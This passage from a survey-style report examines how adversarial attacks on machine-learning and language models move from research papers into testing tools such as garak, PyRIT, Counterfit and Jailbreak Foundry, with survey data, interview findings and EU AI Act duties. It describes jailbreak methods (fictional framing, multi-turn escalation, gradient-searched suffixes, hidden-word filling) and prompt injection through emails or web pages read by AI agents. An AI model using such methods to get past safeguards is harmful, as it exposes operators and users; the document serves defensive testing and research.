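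| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Systems that give it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without the model | 34.6% |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor (poisoning that plants a secret trigger) | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

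The remaining attack, attribute inference, tries to learn general properties of the training data and needs access to the model. The paper calls the models in the 4.1% "vulnerable" to white-box evasion, which goes too far. An outsider could attempt the attack on them, but nobody tried it. About a quarter of the respondents also left at least one access question unanswered.

The low figure for poisoning is only partly reassuring. At least 42% of the respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders took some of that data from public sources, where an attacker might tamper with it before the company collects it.

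The survey also compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that systems allow. Eight of the 11 black-box evasion papers in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. Most allowed either 0 to 99 queries or an unlimited number. However, an attack that takes 1,000 queries also works on every system that allows more, so the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% figure suggests. Together, those groups make up about 24% of respondents.

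A quarter of the respondents gave outsiders no access to the data, inputs, outputs or model. It may well be sensible for them not to pay for a test of outside attacks, though employees and customers could still have access. Not testing is harder to defend for the third of respondents who accepted queries from anyone and returned the results.

Grosse and colleagues left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Their figures therefore don't cover companies that have since connected a purchased language model to their email and documents.

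### What changed with language models

Anyone can send text to a public chatbot, so attackers' access is mostly no longer in question. Users can post a chatbot's reply to a jailbreak online, where managers can see the failure, which was never the case with evasion attacks. Companies began to employ people to look for these failures, and red teaming became a job title for people with no background in network security.

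For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or were close to it, including technology company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews suggest that having a red team does not guarantee thorough testing. Eleven interviewees described testing that started only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release, when a serious finding meant expensive rework. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

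Another team was testing weather-prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors that fed it. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's design. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Regulation did create demand, but only for the tests that regulators would check. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms from the authorities and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender. China's content rules are unusual, so the keyword lists may not have close equivalents elsewhere, but companies in other countries surely have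 the same incentive to do the minimum.

Red teamers still lacked suitable tools. Eleven of the 15 interviewed had high hopes for automated testing but did not rely on the available products, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Their complaint resembles the one from 2020, but the two groups of interviewees differ too much for the comparison to show a trend.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 makers and users of datasets of hostile prompts used in testing. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. Twenty regarded red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts, and 19 worked on single messages, although real users hold conversations. One researcher disliked rewriting prompts because he felt it contributed little technically, yet Microsoft's red team has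 found simple prompts of this kind to be among the most useful attacks. The work that earns credit in research can evidently still be quite different from the work that testers need.

### How attacks reach penetration testers

A company that does want a test often hires conventional security testers. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 of them, mainly in Central Europe, all with at least four years in IT security. Their specialties included websites, internal networks and industrial equipment, and none of them listed machine learning as one.

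All of them felt they had to keep learning. Their most common source was Twitter, followed by YouTube, blogs, Reddit, GitHub and online courses, along with colleagues and conferences. Academic papers are not on the list. In the survey by Kakkad and colleagues, one of the 12 professionals mentioned reading conference proceedings on machine-learning security.

Testers also have little time for papers. A typical penetration test occupies one or two people for five to ten days, and a vulnerability assessment, which checks many systems less deeply, takes one person two to four. All 12 interviewees used ready-made tools, and only three also wrote their own. Several said that even an existing tool could take too long to set up for a short job. If a researcher's code needs three days of setup before it runs on the client's model, that takes up more than half of a five-day test. One interviewee was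 moving away from fuzzing, a well-established technique that feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, because it took too much time and computing power.

An attack from the literature therefore has to reach these testers in some other form, probably through a smaller group of security researchers who read papers and turn the useful ones into blog posts, conference talks and tool modules. This is an inference from Happe and Cito's interviews, as they did not trace any attack along this route. It fits the testers' preference for tools that other users could extend quickly as new exploits appeared.

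Cost also discourages testing with the most powerful attacks. Clients rarely paid for a full review of their source code, even though the testers overwhelmingly recommended that clients share more inside information, because it saves time and improves coverage. A gradient-based test requires comparable access to the model. Clients who will not pay for such thorough testing of ordinary software are unlikely to pay for it on machine learning systems.

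### The case for ordinary security first

These companies may be right to wait. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should secure the system around the model before they try to make the model itself robust, meaning hard to fool. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Cheaper measures can stop many attacks. A company can digitally sign its training data to reveal tampering, require a credit card to query the model, add handwritten rules, or retrain so often that old attacks stop working.

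They support this with a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the expected costs per input are

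$$\text{normal: } (1-p)(1-A) + kp \qquad \text{robust: } (1-p+kp)(1-A+z)$$

Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

Raff and colleagues work through the case where both kinds of error cost the same ($k = 1$). If the non-robust model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, $z$ is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting the cost of training it, and few robust models would be that accurate.

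However, the conclusion depends heavily on $k$. With the other numbers unchanged, an attack that costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake lowers the required accuracy to 86.3%, and one that costs 100 times as much lowers it to 47.3%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. In their example, an honest customer may repay a loan approved in error, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, though, the required accuracy rises back to about 94.1% even at the hundredfold cost.

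So a company needs to know how often it is under attack, and most don't. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on their models. Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the model's decisions, which puts an upper limit on $p$. This is good advice, but $p$ can change, because criminals who find an attack that works will presumably use it more.

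Raff and colleagues also rate each type of attack by their own judgment. They call black-box evasion realistic but consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company. The attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter show how much that depends on the company. Raff and colleagues themselves make exceptions for models that attackers can take apart on their own computers and for companies that have already had data stolen. In one case, attackers could get malicious files past an antivirus product by adding text from its list of trusted software. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in that case.

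The argument is persuasive as advice against buying robust models by default, but it is a much weaker reason not to test. Trying an attack costs far less than retraining a model to resist it, and helps a company find out whether it is one of the exceptions. Raff and colleagues themselves suggest that more thorough red-team analysis and better system design could have been enough in most of the cases they studied.

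### What European law requires

The EU AI Act could create demand for security testing in organisations whose managers see no need for it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. This list covers most of the attack families in the research literature, but the article does not prescribe a particular test or set a maximum success rate for attacks.

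Article 55 is more explicit about testing. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations falls into this category.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 15 was due to apply a year later, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that this law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

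For now, the explicit duty to run adversarial tests applies to the few developers of the largest models, and they already have red teams. A company that builds a recruitment screener on one of those models does not have to meet Article 15 of the EU AI Act until December 2027 at the earliest.

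## How an attack in a paper becomes a module in a tool

Security testers rely on ready-made tools and rarely have time to repair a researcher's code during a job. Before they can use a published attack, someone has to rewrite it to run on systems its inventors never saw. Most of this work is ordinary programming, but it can change the attack, sometimes without anyone noticing.

### What research code lacks

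DeepInception, a jailbreak from 2023, puts a forbidden request inside a fictional scenario. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted only 18 lines of attack code in DeepInception's 536-line repository. The code around an attack typically loads the test questions, sends them to a particular model, logs the answers and calculates a success rate. That code suits the original paper's experiment but makes the attack awkward to use for anything else.

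Fang and colleagues ran into several obstacles while repackaging 30 published jailbreaks. One repository consisted mostly of code for exchanging messages with specific models. Another was a notebook, a document of code and notes that a person runs piece by piece. A third relied on a helper model whose provider was unavailable, so the repackaged version used another model. Some papers also omitted settings that affect the result, such as how often to retry a failed attempt.

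A tool solves much of this with a stable interface, a fixed set of operations that every attack can use on every model. Suppose a team wants to run 20 attacks on ten models. If each combination needs its own connecting code, the team may have to write 200 pieces. With a shared interface, it needs one piece for each attack and one for each model, or 30 in total. When Fang and colleagues moved 19 codebases onto a shared library, the code shrank from 22,714 lines to 9,549.

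Testers of image classifiers have had such libraries for years, but Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) write in *garak* that red teams testing language models had to wait for researchers to publish their code or implement the attack themselves. Even published code often needed "significant modification to run in a general setting".

### One wrapper for every model

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library for programmers, in 2018. The tester places the model inside a wrapper, a piece of code that offers the same operations whatever software the model's developers used. The two operations that matter most for evasion return the model's output for an input and the gradient of the loss.

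With the toy detector from the first section, the fast gradient sign method would request the gradient for the malicious file and receive numbers proportional to −2, 1 and −3. Their signs give the same down, up, down change as before. The attack code works the same way whether the three numbers describe a file or an image, so a programmer can write it once, and the owner of a new model only has to write the wrapper.

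The wrapper can't supply gradients for a web service that returns only labels, so the tester must choose a black-box attack. The library usually outputs a list of altered numbers, which the tester still has to turn into a working file or web page.

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) credits the toolbox with supporting many kinds of data, including audio, video and tables, but says that learning to write customised attacks takes a long time. It also points out that the toolbox depends on researchers to add their own methods. Researchers have little reason to spend another week adding an attack to someone else's library once they have published the paper.

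### A scanner for language models

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that sends packets to a network and works out from the replies which machines and services are there. garak sends prompts to a language model and examines the answers. It has four main kinds of component:

- A generator connects garak to the system under test. It can be a commercial model, a model on the tester's own computer, or any program that takes text and returns text.
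- A probe holds an attack, or a family of similar attacks, aimed at one kind of weakness. Some probes send thousands of prompts in a run.
- A detector examines the answers for signs that the attack worked. Some detectors look for telltale words and others are trained classifiers. One checks whether a software package that the model recommended exists, because criminals can register an invented name and put malware there.
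- A buff alters the prompts on their way to the model, for example by paraphrasing them, encoding them or putting them in lower case.

A fifth part, the harness, runs the chosen probes and passes the answers to the right detectors. A contributor can add a new attack by writing a probe, without changing the other parts. Derczynski and colleagues compare this with Metasploit, the shared collection of exploits that conventional penetration testers use.

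Most garak probes send a fixed list of prompts. A few are adaptive: a second language model converses with the target and generates each new message based on the target's answers. The garak developers trained that model on conversations in which earlier targets had failed.

### A computed jailbreak, from paper to report

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, searches for jailbreak suffixes. In each round, the program uses the gradient to choose a batch of token replacements, tests them, and keeps the best one. Nasr and colleagues later adapted GCG to attack Gmail's file classifier.

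In garak, the attack comes in two forms. One is a probe that contains precomputed prompts. The other lets the tester run the search again to produce new strings, which requires a model whose gradients the tester can compute.

To check a company's chatbot with the ready-made form, a tester sets the chatbot as the generator in the configuration and selects the GCG probe. The harness takes the stored prompts, uses a buff to produce variants if the tester requested them, sends all the prompts to the chatbot, and passes the answers to a detector. garak writes each prompt, answer and verdict to a log, copies the apparent successes into a separate "hit log", and produces a web page that lists the most successful probes first. The page can group results by several published lists of risks, including the OWASP Top 10 for language models, which many security teams already know.

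The tester can do all of this without understanding gradients, which is the purpose of the tool. But the ready-made probe replays the results of an old search against a new target, rather than repeating the search that made GCG interesting. Derczynski and colleagues warn that well-protected models may recognise some or all of the stored prompts. If the chatbot resists every one, the tester learns that these strings fail, but very little about how the chatbot would fare against a fresh search. Lempinen and colleagues count the heavy use of fixed prompts among garak's main limitations.

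### Parts for building an attack

PyRIT began as a set of scripts that Microsoft's red team wrote for individual jobs. It is a framework that gives the tester parts to assemble instead of one command to run. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) list six kinds of part in *PyRIT*. Targets connect to systems, datasets hold prompts and templates, and converters transform a prompt before the target receives it. Scorers evaluate the answers, and memory records everything. An orchestrator combines these parts into an attack strategy.

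A simple orchestrator sends a list of converted prompts and stops. A more complex one has a language model write each new message based on the scorer's rating of the last answer. Many published jailbreaks follow this loop and differ mainly in how they choose the next attempt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), for example, explores several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. A programmer adding such a method to the tool can reuse the existing target, scorer and memory, and write only the strategy.

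A target in PyRIT can be anything that moves text from one place to another, not just a chatbot. A tester can have PyRIT send an email or put text on a web page that an AI system will later read, and so test prompt injection through the route a real attacker would take. PyRIT's memory keeps both the original prompt and the converted one, so testers can still read what was sent when the target received a translation or a cipher.

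| Task | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system | Model wrapper | Generator | Target |
| Carry out the attack | Attack function | Probe | Orchestrator |
| Vary the input | Inside the attack function | Buff | Converter |
| Judge the result | The tester compares labels | Detector | Scorer |
| Keep records | The tester's own code | Report and hit log | Memory |

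Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, a game in which the player tries to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four of ten levels. Although the researchers had developed PyRIT themselves, they had to code a new target and scorers to use it on the game.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that PyRIT took Microsoft's red team from fully manual probing to manual work with automated support. One benefit is that the team can run the same prompt many times and estimate how often the model complies. A single attempt may mislead, because a language model can refuse a prompt and comply with it a minute later.

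### What the packager leaves out or adds

The Red Queen attack shows how much can change between the paper and the module. In this jailbreak, the user spends several messages claiming to be worried about someone else's harmful plan and asking for help in preventing it. The paper combines 40 scenarios with 14 categories of harm to make 560 conversations.

Lempinen and colleagues selected 25 of these by hand for their framework, AVISE. They judged that hundreds of similar attacks would often be too many for someone who only wanted to know whether a system had this weakness. They chose cases that would be harmful whatever the product was for. Both decisions are sensible for a scanner. They also added a language model, which the original lacked, to adapt the attack during the conversation.

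The module therefore uses less than 5% of the published cases and a more flexible attacker. Its success rate might be higher or lower than the paper's, and neither result would show whether the programmers had made a mistake. This difficulty is common in packaging attacks, because a tool's users want something short and broadly applicable, while anyone checking the module wants it to match the original.

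### Wrong defaults and silent failures

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) was the first large-scale comparison of the attack libraries on equal terms. It collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six public libraries and the original authors, and ran them on nine image classifiers. It kept the default settings, as a hurried tester presumably would, and allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image.

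They did not rank the attacks by success rate alone, because success rate depends on the chosen limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change. Suppose the smallest changes known to fool the model on four images have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. The implementation under test needs changes of 2, 2 and 4 for the first three images and fails on the last. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, the implementation succeeds on two of the four images, which equals the best known result, so it looks perfect.

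AttackBench instead measures the area under the curve that shows the model's accuracy as $\varepsilon$ grows. A smaller area means a stronger attack. An implementation's score, which Cinà and colleagues call its optimality, is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area for this implementation}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area for the best known results}}$$

where $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the change at which the best known results fool it every time. In the example, $\rho$ is 1 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 4. The area for the best results is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 2.5. The area for the implementation is the average of 2, 2, 4 and 4, or 3, because a failure counts as the full 4. The score is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or about 67%.

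The same attack scored very differently in different libraries. In a test on small colour images with a limit on the total change across all pixels, APGD, a strong attack that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default in the toolbox, which started each search from five random points instead of the original's one. The extra starts used up the allowed computation before the search could try smaller changes.

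The 26% figure has become the study's best-known result, but it may depend on the cap of 2,000 passes. Restarting a search usually makes it stronger when computing time is plentiful, but the default was a bad match for that cap. Without the cap, a tester might have seen a much smaller gap or none. With a limit on each pixel separately, as in the earlier sections, the toolbox's version scored 77.5%, compared with 97.5% for the original.

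An attack's original code wasn't always the best version to package in a tool. On larger photographs, with a limit on how much each pixel could change, the original APGD code scored 39.1%, while a version in a library called AdvLib scored 97%. The two used different loss functions by default.

Other faults were simple programming errors. One implementation crashed if any of its starting points failed to fool the model, and two others tried to read past the end of a list. A search that finishes but returns a poor answer is more dangerous than a crash, because the tester may miss the fault and conclude that the model is robust.

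A common silent fault is to return the last input the search tried instead of the best. A search can fool the model at step 40, then move away from that input and finish at step 100 with one the model classifies correctly. The library then reports a failure although the search found a successful attack. Cinà and colleagues take this observation from *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), an earlier paper by Pintor, Demetrio and others on debugging attacks. AttackBench avoids the problem by recording every input the search tries and keeping the best.

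Testers can catch some silent failures by removing the limit on how much an attack may change the image. Any sound attack should then succeed every time, because it could in effect swap the image for another one. In AttackBench, one attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 38% to 43% of the small images without a limit, so the fault must lie in the attack or its settings.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) connects these findings with the robustness duties in the EU AI Act. A company could test a model with a weak implementation of an attack, certify the model in good faith, and leave its users exposed to anyone with a better implementation. The paper reuses the earlier measurements without retesting the libraries, and the maintainers may have changed the defaults since then. AttackBench covers only image classifiers, and nobody appears to have done a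 comparable audit of the jailbreak modules in garak and PyRIT.

### Language models that write the module

Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry to automate the packaging with three language-model agents. A planner reads the paper and any official code, then writes a detailed specification with the steps, prompts and default values. A coder turns the specification into a module for a shared library and runs a short test. An auditor then compares the module with the specification line by line, without running the module, and sends it back if anything is missing or different. This repeats until the auditor accepts the module or the agents reach the limit on rounds.

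The system then runs the finished module under the paper's conditions, using the same target model, test questions and judge where possible. If the success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published rate, another agent gets one attempt to find the cause and fix the module.

The agents packaged 30 attacks, 22 of them with official code and eight from the papers' text alone. Writing and testing a module took 28.2 minutes on average and 96 minutes at most, not counting the full evaluation. Fang and colleagues say that attacks packaged by hand take weeks or months to reach evaluation frameworks, though they give no measurements. All 30 attacks use only text and do not need gradients, so the agents were not tested on methods like GCG, which needs gradients.

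Fang and colleagues packaged five of the attacks twice, once with the official code and once without it. The modules succeeded 86.3% of the time with the code and 66.5% without it, while the papers had reported an average of 77.0%. The code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points for GTA, an attack that holds a long conversation based on game theory, but by only about five points for an attack that mostly fills in a template. The code mainly supplied details that the papers had left out, such as the exact format in which a model had to answer.

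The planner was the part most sensitive to a change of model. When Fang and colleagues used a different model as the planner, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. When they removed the planner altogether, the rate fell only to 94%. The coder evidently did worse with a bad specification than with none, although each condition was run only once.

### What an average deviation of 0.26 points means

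*Jailbreak Foundry* reports that its modules' success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual modules ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

The average is small because the errors cancel. Fourteen modules did better than their papers, by a total of 92.5 points, and fourteen did worse, by a total of 84.8. The other two matched exactly. The difference of 7.7 points, divided by 30 attacks, is 0.26. A module that was 50 points too strong and another that was 50 points too weak would have an average deviation of zero.

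The mean absolute deviation, which ignores the direction of each error, is a better guide to how far a typical module was from its paper. Fang and colleagues give it as 5.7 points. Three of the deviations they print do not match the success rates beside them, and recalculating from the rates gives 5.9. The same rates show that the cancellation was not entirely random:

| Source for the module | Attacks | Mean deviation | Mean absolute deviation |
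|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and official code | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| Paper alone | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 |
| All | 30 | +0.26 | 5.9 |

Modules built from the text alone tended to be too weak, and those built with code tended to be slightly too strong, so averaging the two groups hides both tendencies.

The repair step also raised the average, because only modules that fell far short went through it. It reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. That 8.6-point improvement on six of the 30 attacks added about 1.7 points to the overall mean, which would otherwise have been around −1.5. A module that was 20 points too strong was not re-examined, although its result was further from its paper's than that of any weak module in the final results.

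That module implements SATA-MLM, which hides the key words of a request and has the model fill them in. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to more persistent retries and a steadier focus on the main hidden word. A security tester may welcome the stronger attack, but it makes a new model look weaker than it is when someone compares its results with the figures in the paper.

Identical success rates would not prove that the module contains the right attack, because two different jailbreaks can both succeed every time against a weak model. Fang and colleagues therefore checked four modules by hand against the original code and scored them from 12 to 16 out of 16. They found substituted default values and some unnecessary fallback code, but no change to how the attacks worked. This is better evidence of fidelity than the average, though it covers only four attacks.

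The judges are another source of error. Three of the papers relied on people to decide whether an answer was harmful, but the reproductions used GPT-4o. A module's results could therefore differ from its paper's even if the attack were implemented correctly.

### From text to images

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PIXJAIL*, applied the same approach to jailbreaks meant to make image generators draw violent or sexual pictures. More pieces have to match here, because the result depends on the generator's settings, the filters that check the prompt and the finished picture, and the judge. Their system therefore builds the evaluation as well as the attack. It also keeps a record of earlier work to use on similar papers, and it reconsiders modules that come out too strong or too weak.

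The system packaged 11 attacks in an average of 778 seconds, or about 13 minutes. People also checked all the generated evaluation code, but the paper does not report how long that took, so the time a real team would save is uncertain.

Sheng and colleagues report an average error of 2.1 percentage points, but this again allows overshoots to offset undershoots. The mean absolute error, calculated from their individual results, is about 3.8 points. It is about 1.4 points for the seven attacks with official code and 7.9 for the four without. The largest error, 16.1 points, was for an attack with no code. With only 11 attacks, the exact figures don't mean much, but both projects suggest that publishing working code helps testers more than writing a slightly better description.

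A module can reproduce an attack faithfully and still be of little use against a current product. On three openly available image generators, the 11 attacks succeeded between about 50% and 97% of the time. None reached 4% on GPT-image-2, a commercial model from OpenAI. DACA's success rate, for example, fell from more than 94% on the open models to 2.4%. Researchers had developed most of the attacks on older open models, and repackaging the code did not update the attacks.

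### How long the delay has been

It is hard to establish from papers when attacks were first added to the tools, but the papers describing garak and PyRIT list the attacks each tool contained at the time. Comparing these lists with the attacks' publication dates gives an upper limit on the delay between an attack's publication and its addition to a tool. The fast gradient sign method and CleverHans, the early library described in the first section, provide a comparison from the previous decade.

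| Attack | Published | Tool | In the tool by | Delay at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | December 2014 | CleverHans | 2016 | about 2 years |
| GCG | July 2023 | garak | June 2024 | 11 months |
| PAIR | October 2023 | PyRIT | October 2024 | 12 months |
| TAP | December 2023 | PyRIT | October 2024 | 10 months |
| Crescendo | April 2024 | PyRIT | October 2024 | 6 months |

PAIR uses one language model to refine prompts for another, and Crescendo leads a conversation towards a forbidden subject in small steps. The actual delays between an attack's publication and its appearance in a tool may have been much shorter, since a module could have been in use for months before anybody wrote the paper about the tool.

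Connections to tool developers helped some of these attacks. Microsoft researchers invented Crescendo, and Microsoft also develops PyRIT. GCG and TAP entered PyRIT through a collaboration with Stanford. Attacks without such connections may take longer to be added, and the table leaves out those that no major tool adopted. It therefore shows that packaging can take less than a year, but not the typical delay or the share of attacks that are packaged.

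For the attacks in the table, a year is still short compared with the time many organisations take to start testing. Automatic packaging could shorten the delay further, but somebody must still decide which attacks belong in the tool and check what the agents have written. Fang and colleagues warn that a paper or repository could contain a prompt injection aimed at the planner, coder or auditor agent. A system that turns published attacks into tools therefore has to treat every publication as a possible attack.

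## How packaged tools change who tests and what they test

Packaged tools let people run attacks they couldn't have written, but don't give them a reason to. Microsoft made the first big attempt to make machine-learning attacks usable by ordinary security testers, and the history of that attempt suggests that a convenient tool has little effect when few people want the testing.

### Counterfit and the Metasploit model

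In early 2021, Anderson, then at Microsoft, complained that research tools often did not meet business needs. Drawing on a red-team exercise on Microsoft's own systems, he also said that access controls and permissions were still the most important protection for machine learning. Three months later, Microsoft released Counterfit, a free command-line tool meant to narrow the gap between research tools and business needs. It began as a set of scripts, each written to attack a single model, and grew into a program that could attack many.

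Counterfit is mostly a layer over other people's libraries. It runs attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and from TextAttack, a similar library for text, and a later version added AugLy, which makes ordinary edits to images. The user loads a target, picks an attack by name and runs it. Microsoft deliberately borrowed this workflow and its vocabulary from the attack frameworks Metasploit and PowerShell Empire because testers already knew them. Testers could also call Counterfit from their existing tools, which let them attack a model during an otherwise conventional exercise.

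Microsoft recommended using Counterfit with the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It had compiled the matrix with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The matrix, which MITRE later renamed ATLAS, follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of what intruders do on ordinary networks.

In March 2023, MITRE (2023) announced Arsenal, a plug-in that connects Microsoft's Counterfit to CALDERA, MITRE's software for imitating a particular attacker step by step. According to the *Arsenal* documentation, a tester can begin by scanning the victim's network and can practise on deliberately vulnerable model servers. The plug-in was meant for security staff who knew little about machine learning. It came with only a few attacker profiles, and MITRE and Microsoft said they would keep adding more.

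Public work on both tools stopped within the year. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to Arsenal's code to 7 August 2023, five months after the announcement, and the last change to Counterfit's to 4 October 2023. In April 2026, the project page for Microsoft's Counterfit still described version 1.1.0, and its instructions set up Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2024.

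An abandoned tool can still work, and Microsoft said in 2021 that its red team routinely used Counterfit. Nobody seems to have published figures for its use elsewhere. But Counterfit was released when most organisations saw no need for such tests, and it could not create that need. Then chatbots drew attention away from classifiers, and Microsoft's red team built PyRIT. PyRIT is arguably harder to use, since the tester has to assemble an attack from parts, yet it has attracted far more interest than Counterfit did. This suggests that lack of demand held Counterfit back more than difficulty of use did.

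### What automation achieved on Crucible

Testers who automate their attacks may get better results. The largest data set on this comes from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language-model challenges from February 2024 to March 2025. In a typical challenge, a chatbot is told to keep a string of characters secret, and the user tries to make it reveal the string. Users can type prompts into a chat window or send them from a program, and the site provides sample code for doing so.

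When users automated at least part of their work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they did everything by hand. In one case, a program sent 614 requests, more than most people would type by hand, to a chatbot that guarded a database. The last request misspelt the name of the forbidden table, and the chatbot printed the table's contents in a reply worded as a refusal. But one user solved a different challenge by hand in 12 attempts, by phrasing the request as a riddle.

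Crucible did not record who was using a program, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They treated any gap of more than five minutes as the start of a new session. In the clear cases, they counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. A trained classifier and two language models helped with the rest. The counts are slightly inconsistent, because GPT-4o flagged 881 sessions as automated and a flag from either model was supposed to be enough, but the final total is 868. Mulla and colleagues think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

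The abstract's figure of 5.2% for users who employed automation is actually a share of user-challenge pairs. Adding up the number of users on each challenge gives 6,627 such pairs, and the study found automation in 347 of them. The share of users could be quite different, because one person may have automated many challenges. At least about 39 people automated, since 8% of the 492 users on one challenge did, and at most 347 did, if every case came from a different person. The true share of users is therefore between about 2% and 21%.

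The number of attempts has a similar problem. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one, but 868 automated sessions of that size would come to about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the study. The averages do fit the user-challenge pairs almost exactly. On that reading, the published figures work out as follows:

| | Some automation | Manual only |
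|---|---|---|
| User-challenge pairs | 347 | 6,280 |
| Pairs solved | 241 (69.5%) | about 2,990 (47.6%) |
| Average attempts per pair | 472.5 | 8.0 |
| Attempts for each pair solved | about 680 | about 17 |

Automation therefore looks about 40 times less efficient per attempt. Its advantage may come mostly from making more attempts. Suppose every prompt had a 2% chance of working, about the average on the site, and that attempts were independent. Eight prompts would then succeed at least once 15% of the time, and 472 would succeed at least once almost every time, even if the program's prompts were no better than a person's. Real attempts are not independent, but the number of attempts alone could produce a gap of this size.

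Users also chose whether to automate, and someone who writes a script is probably more skilled and more determined than someone who tries a few prompts and leaves. Half the users made 18 or fewer attempts across all the challenges they tried. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge a different selection effect, that automation will be more common on hard challenges because people who solve a challenge within minutes have no reason to write a program.

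Their table of results suggests that difficulty explains little of the overall gap between the two groups. If the users who automated had only matched the manual success rate on each challenge, they would have solved about 48%, practically the same as the manual group. Skill, persistence and automation itself could each explain the gap, and the data can't separate them. An experiment that randomly assigned testers to work with or without a program could.

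The researchers worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells automated testing. They published the table that makes these corrections possible, but "The Automation Advantage" claims more than the data support. Most of the challenges ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products.

### How many organisations use the tools

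Large companies are now buying the makers of these tools. On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026), one of the biggest security companies, announced an agreement to acquire Dreadnode. Customers will describe in plain language what to test, and the software will run more than 100 known attack strategies and rank the findings by severity. Someone could then test an AI system without choosing or writing an attack. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $95 million, according to Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026), which also cautions that the announced integrations are plans, not independent evidence that the product works. The sale had not yet closed.

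Promptfoo has also changed who does the testing, by letting developers run tests without waiting for a specialist. It is a free program, with a paid version for large companies, that simulates attacks on a company's own AI application. Developers can have it run automatically whenever they change their code.

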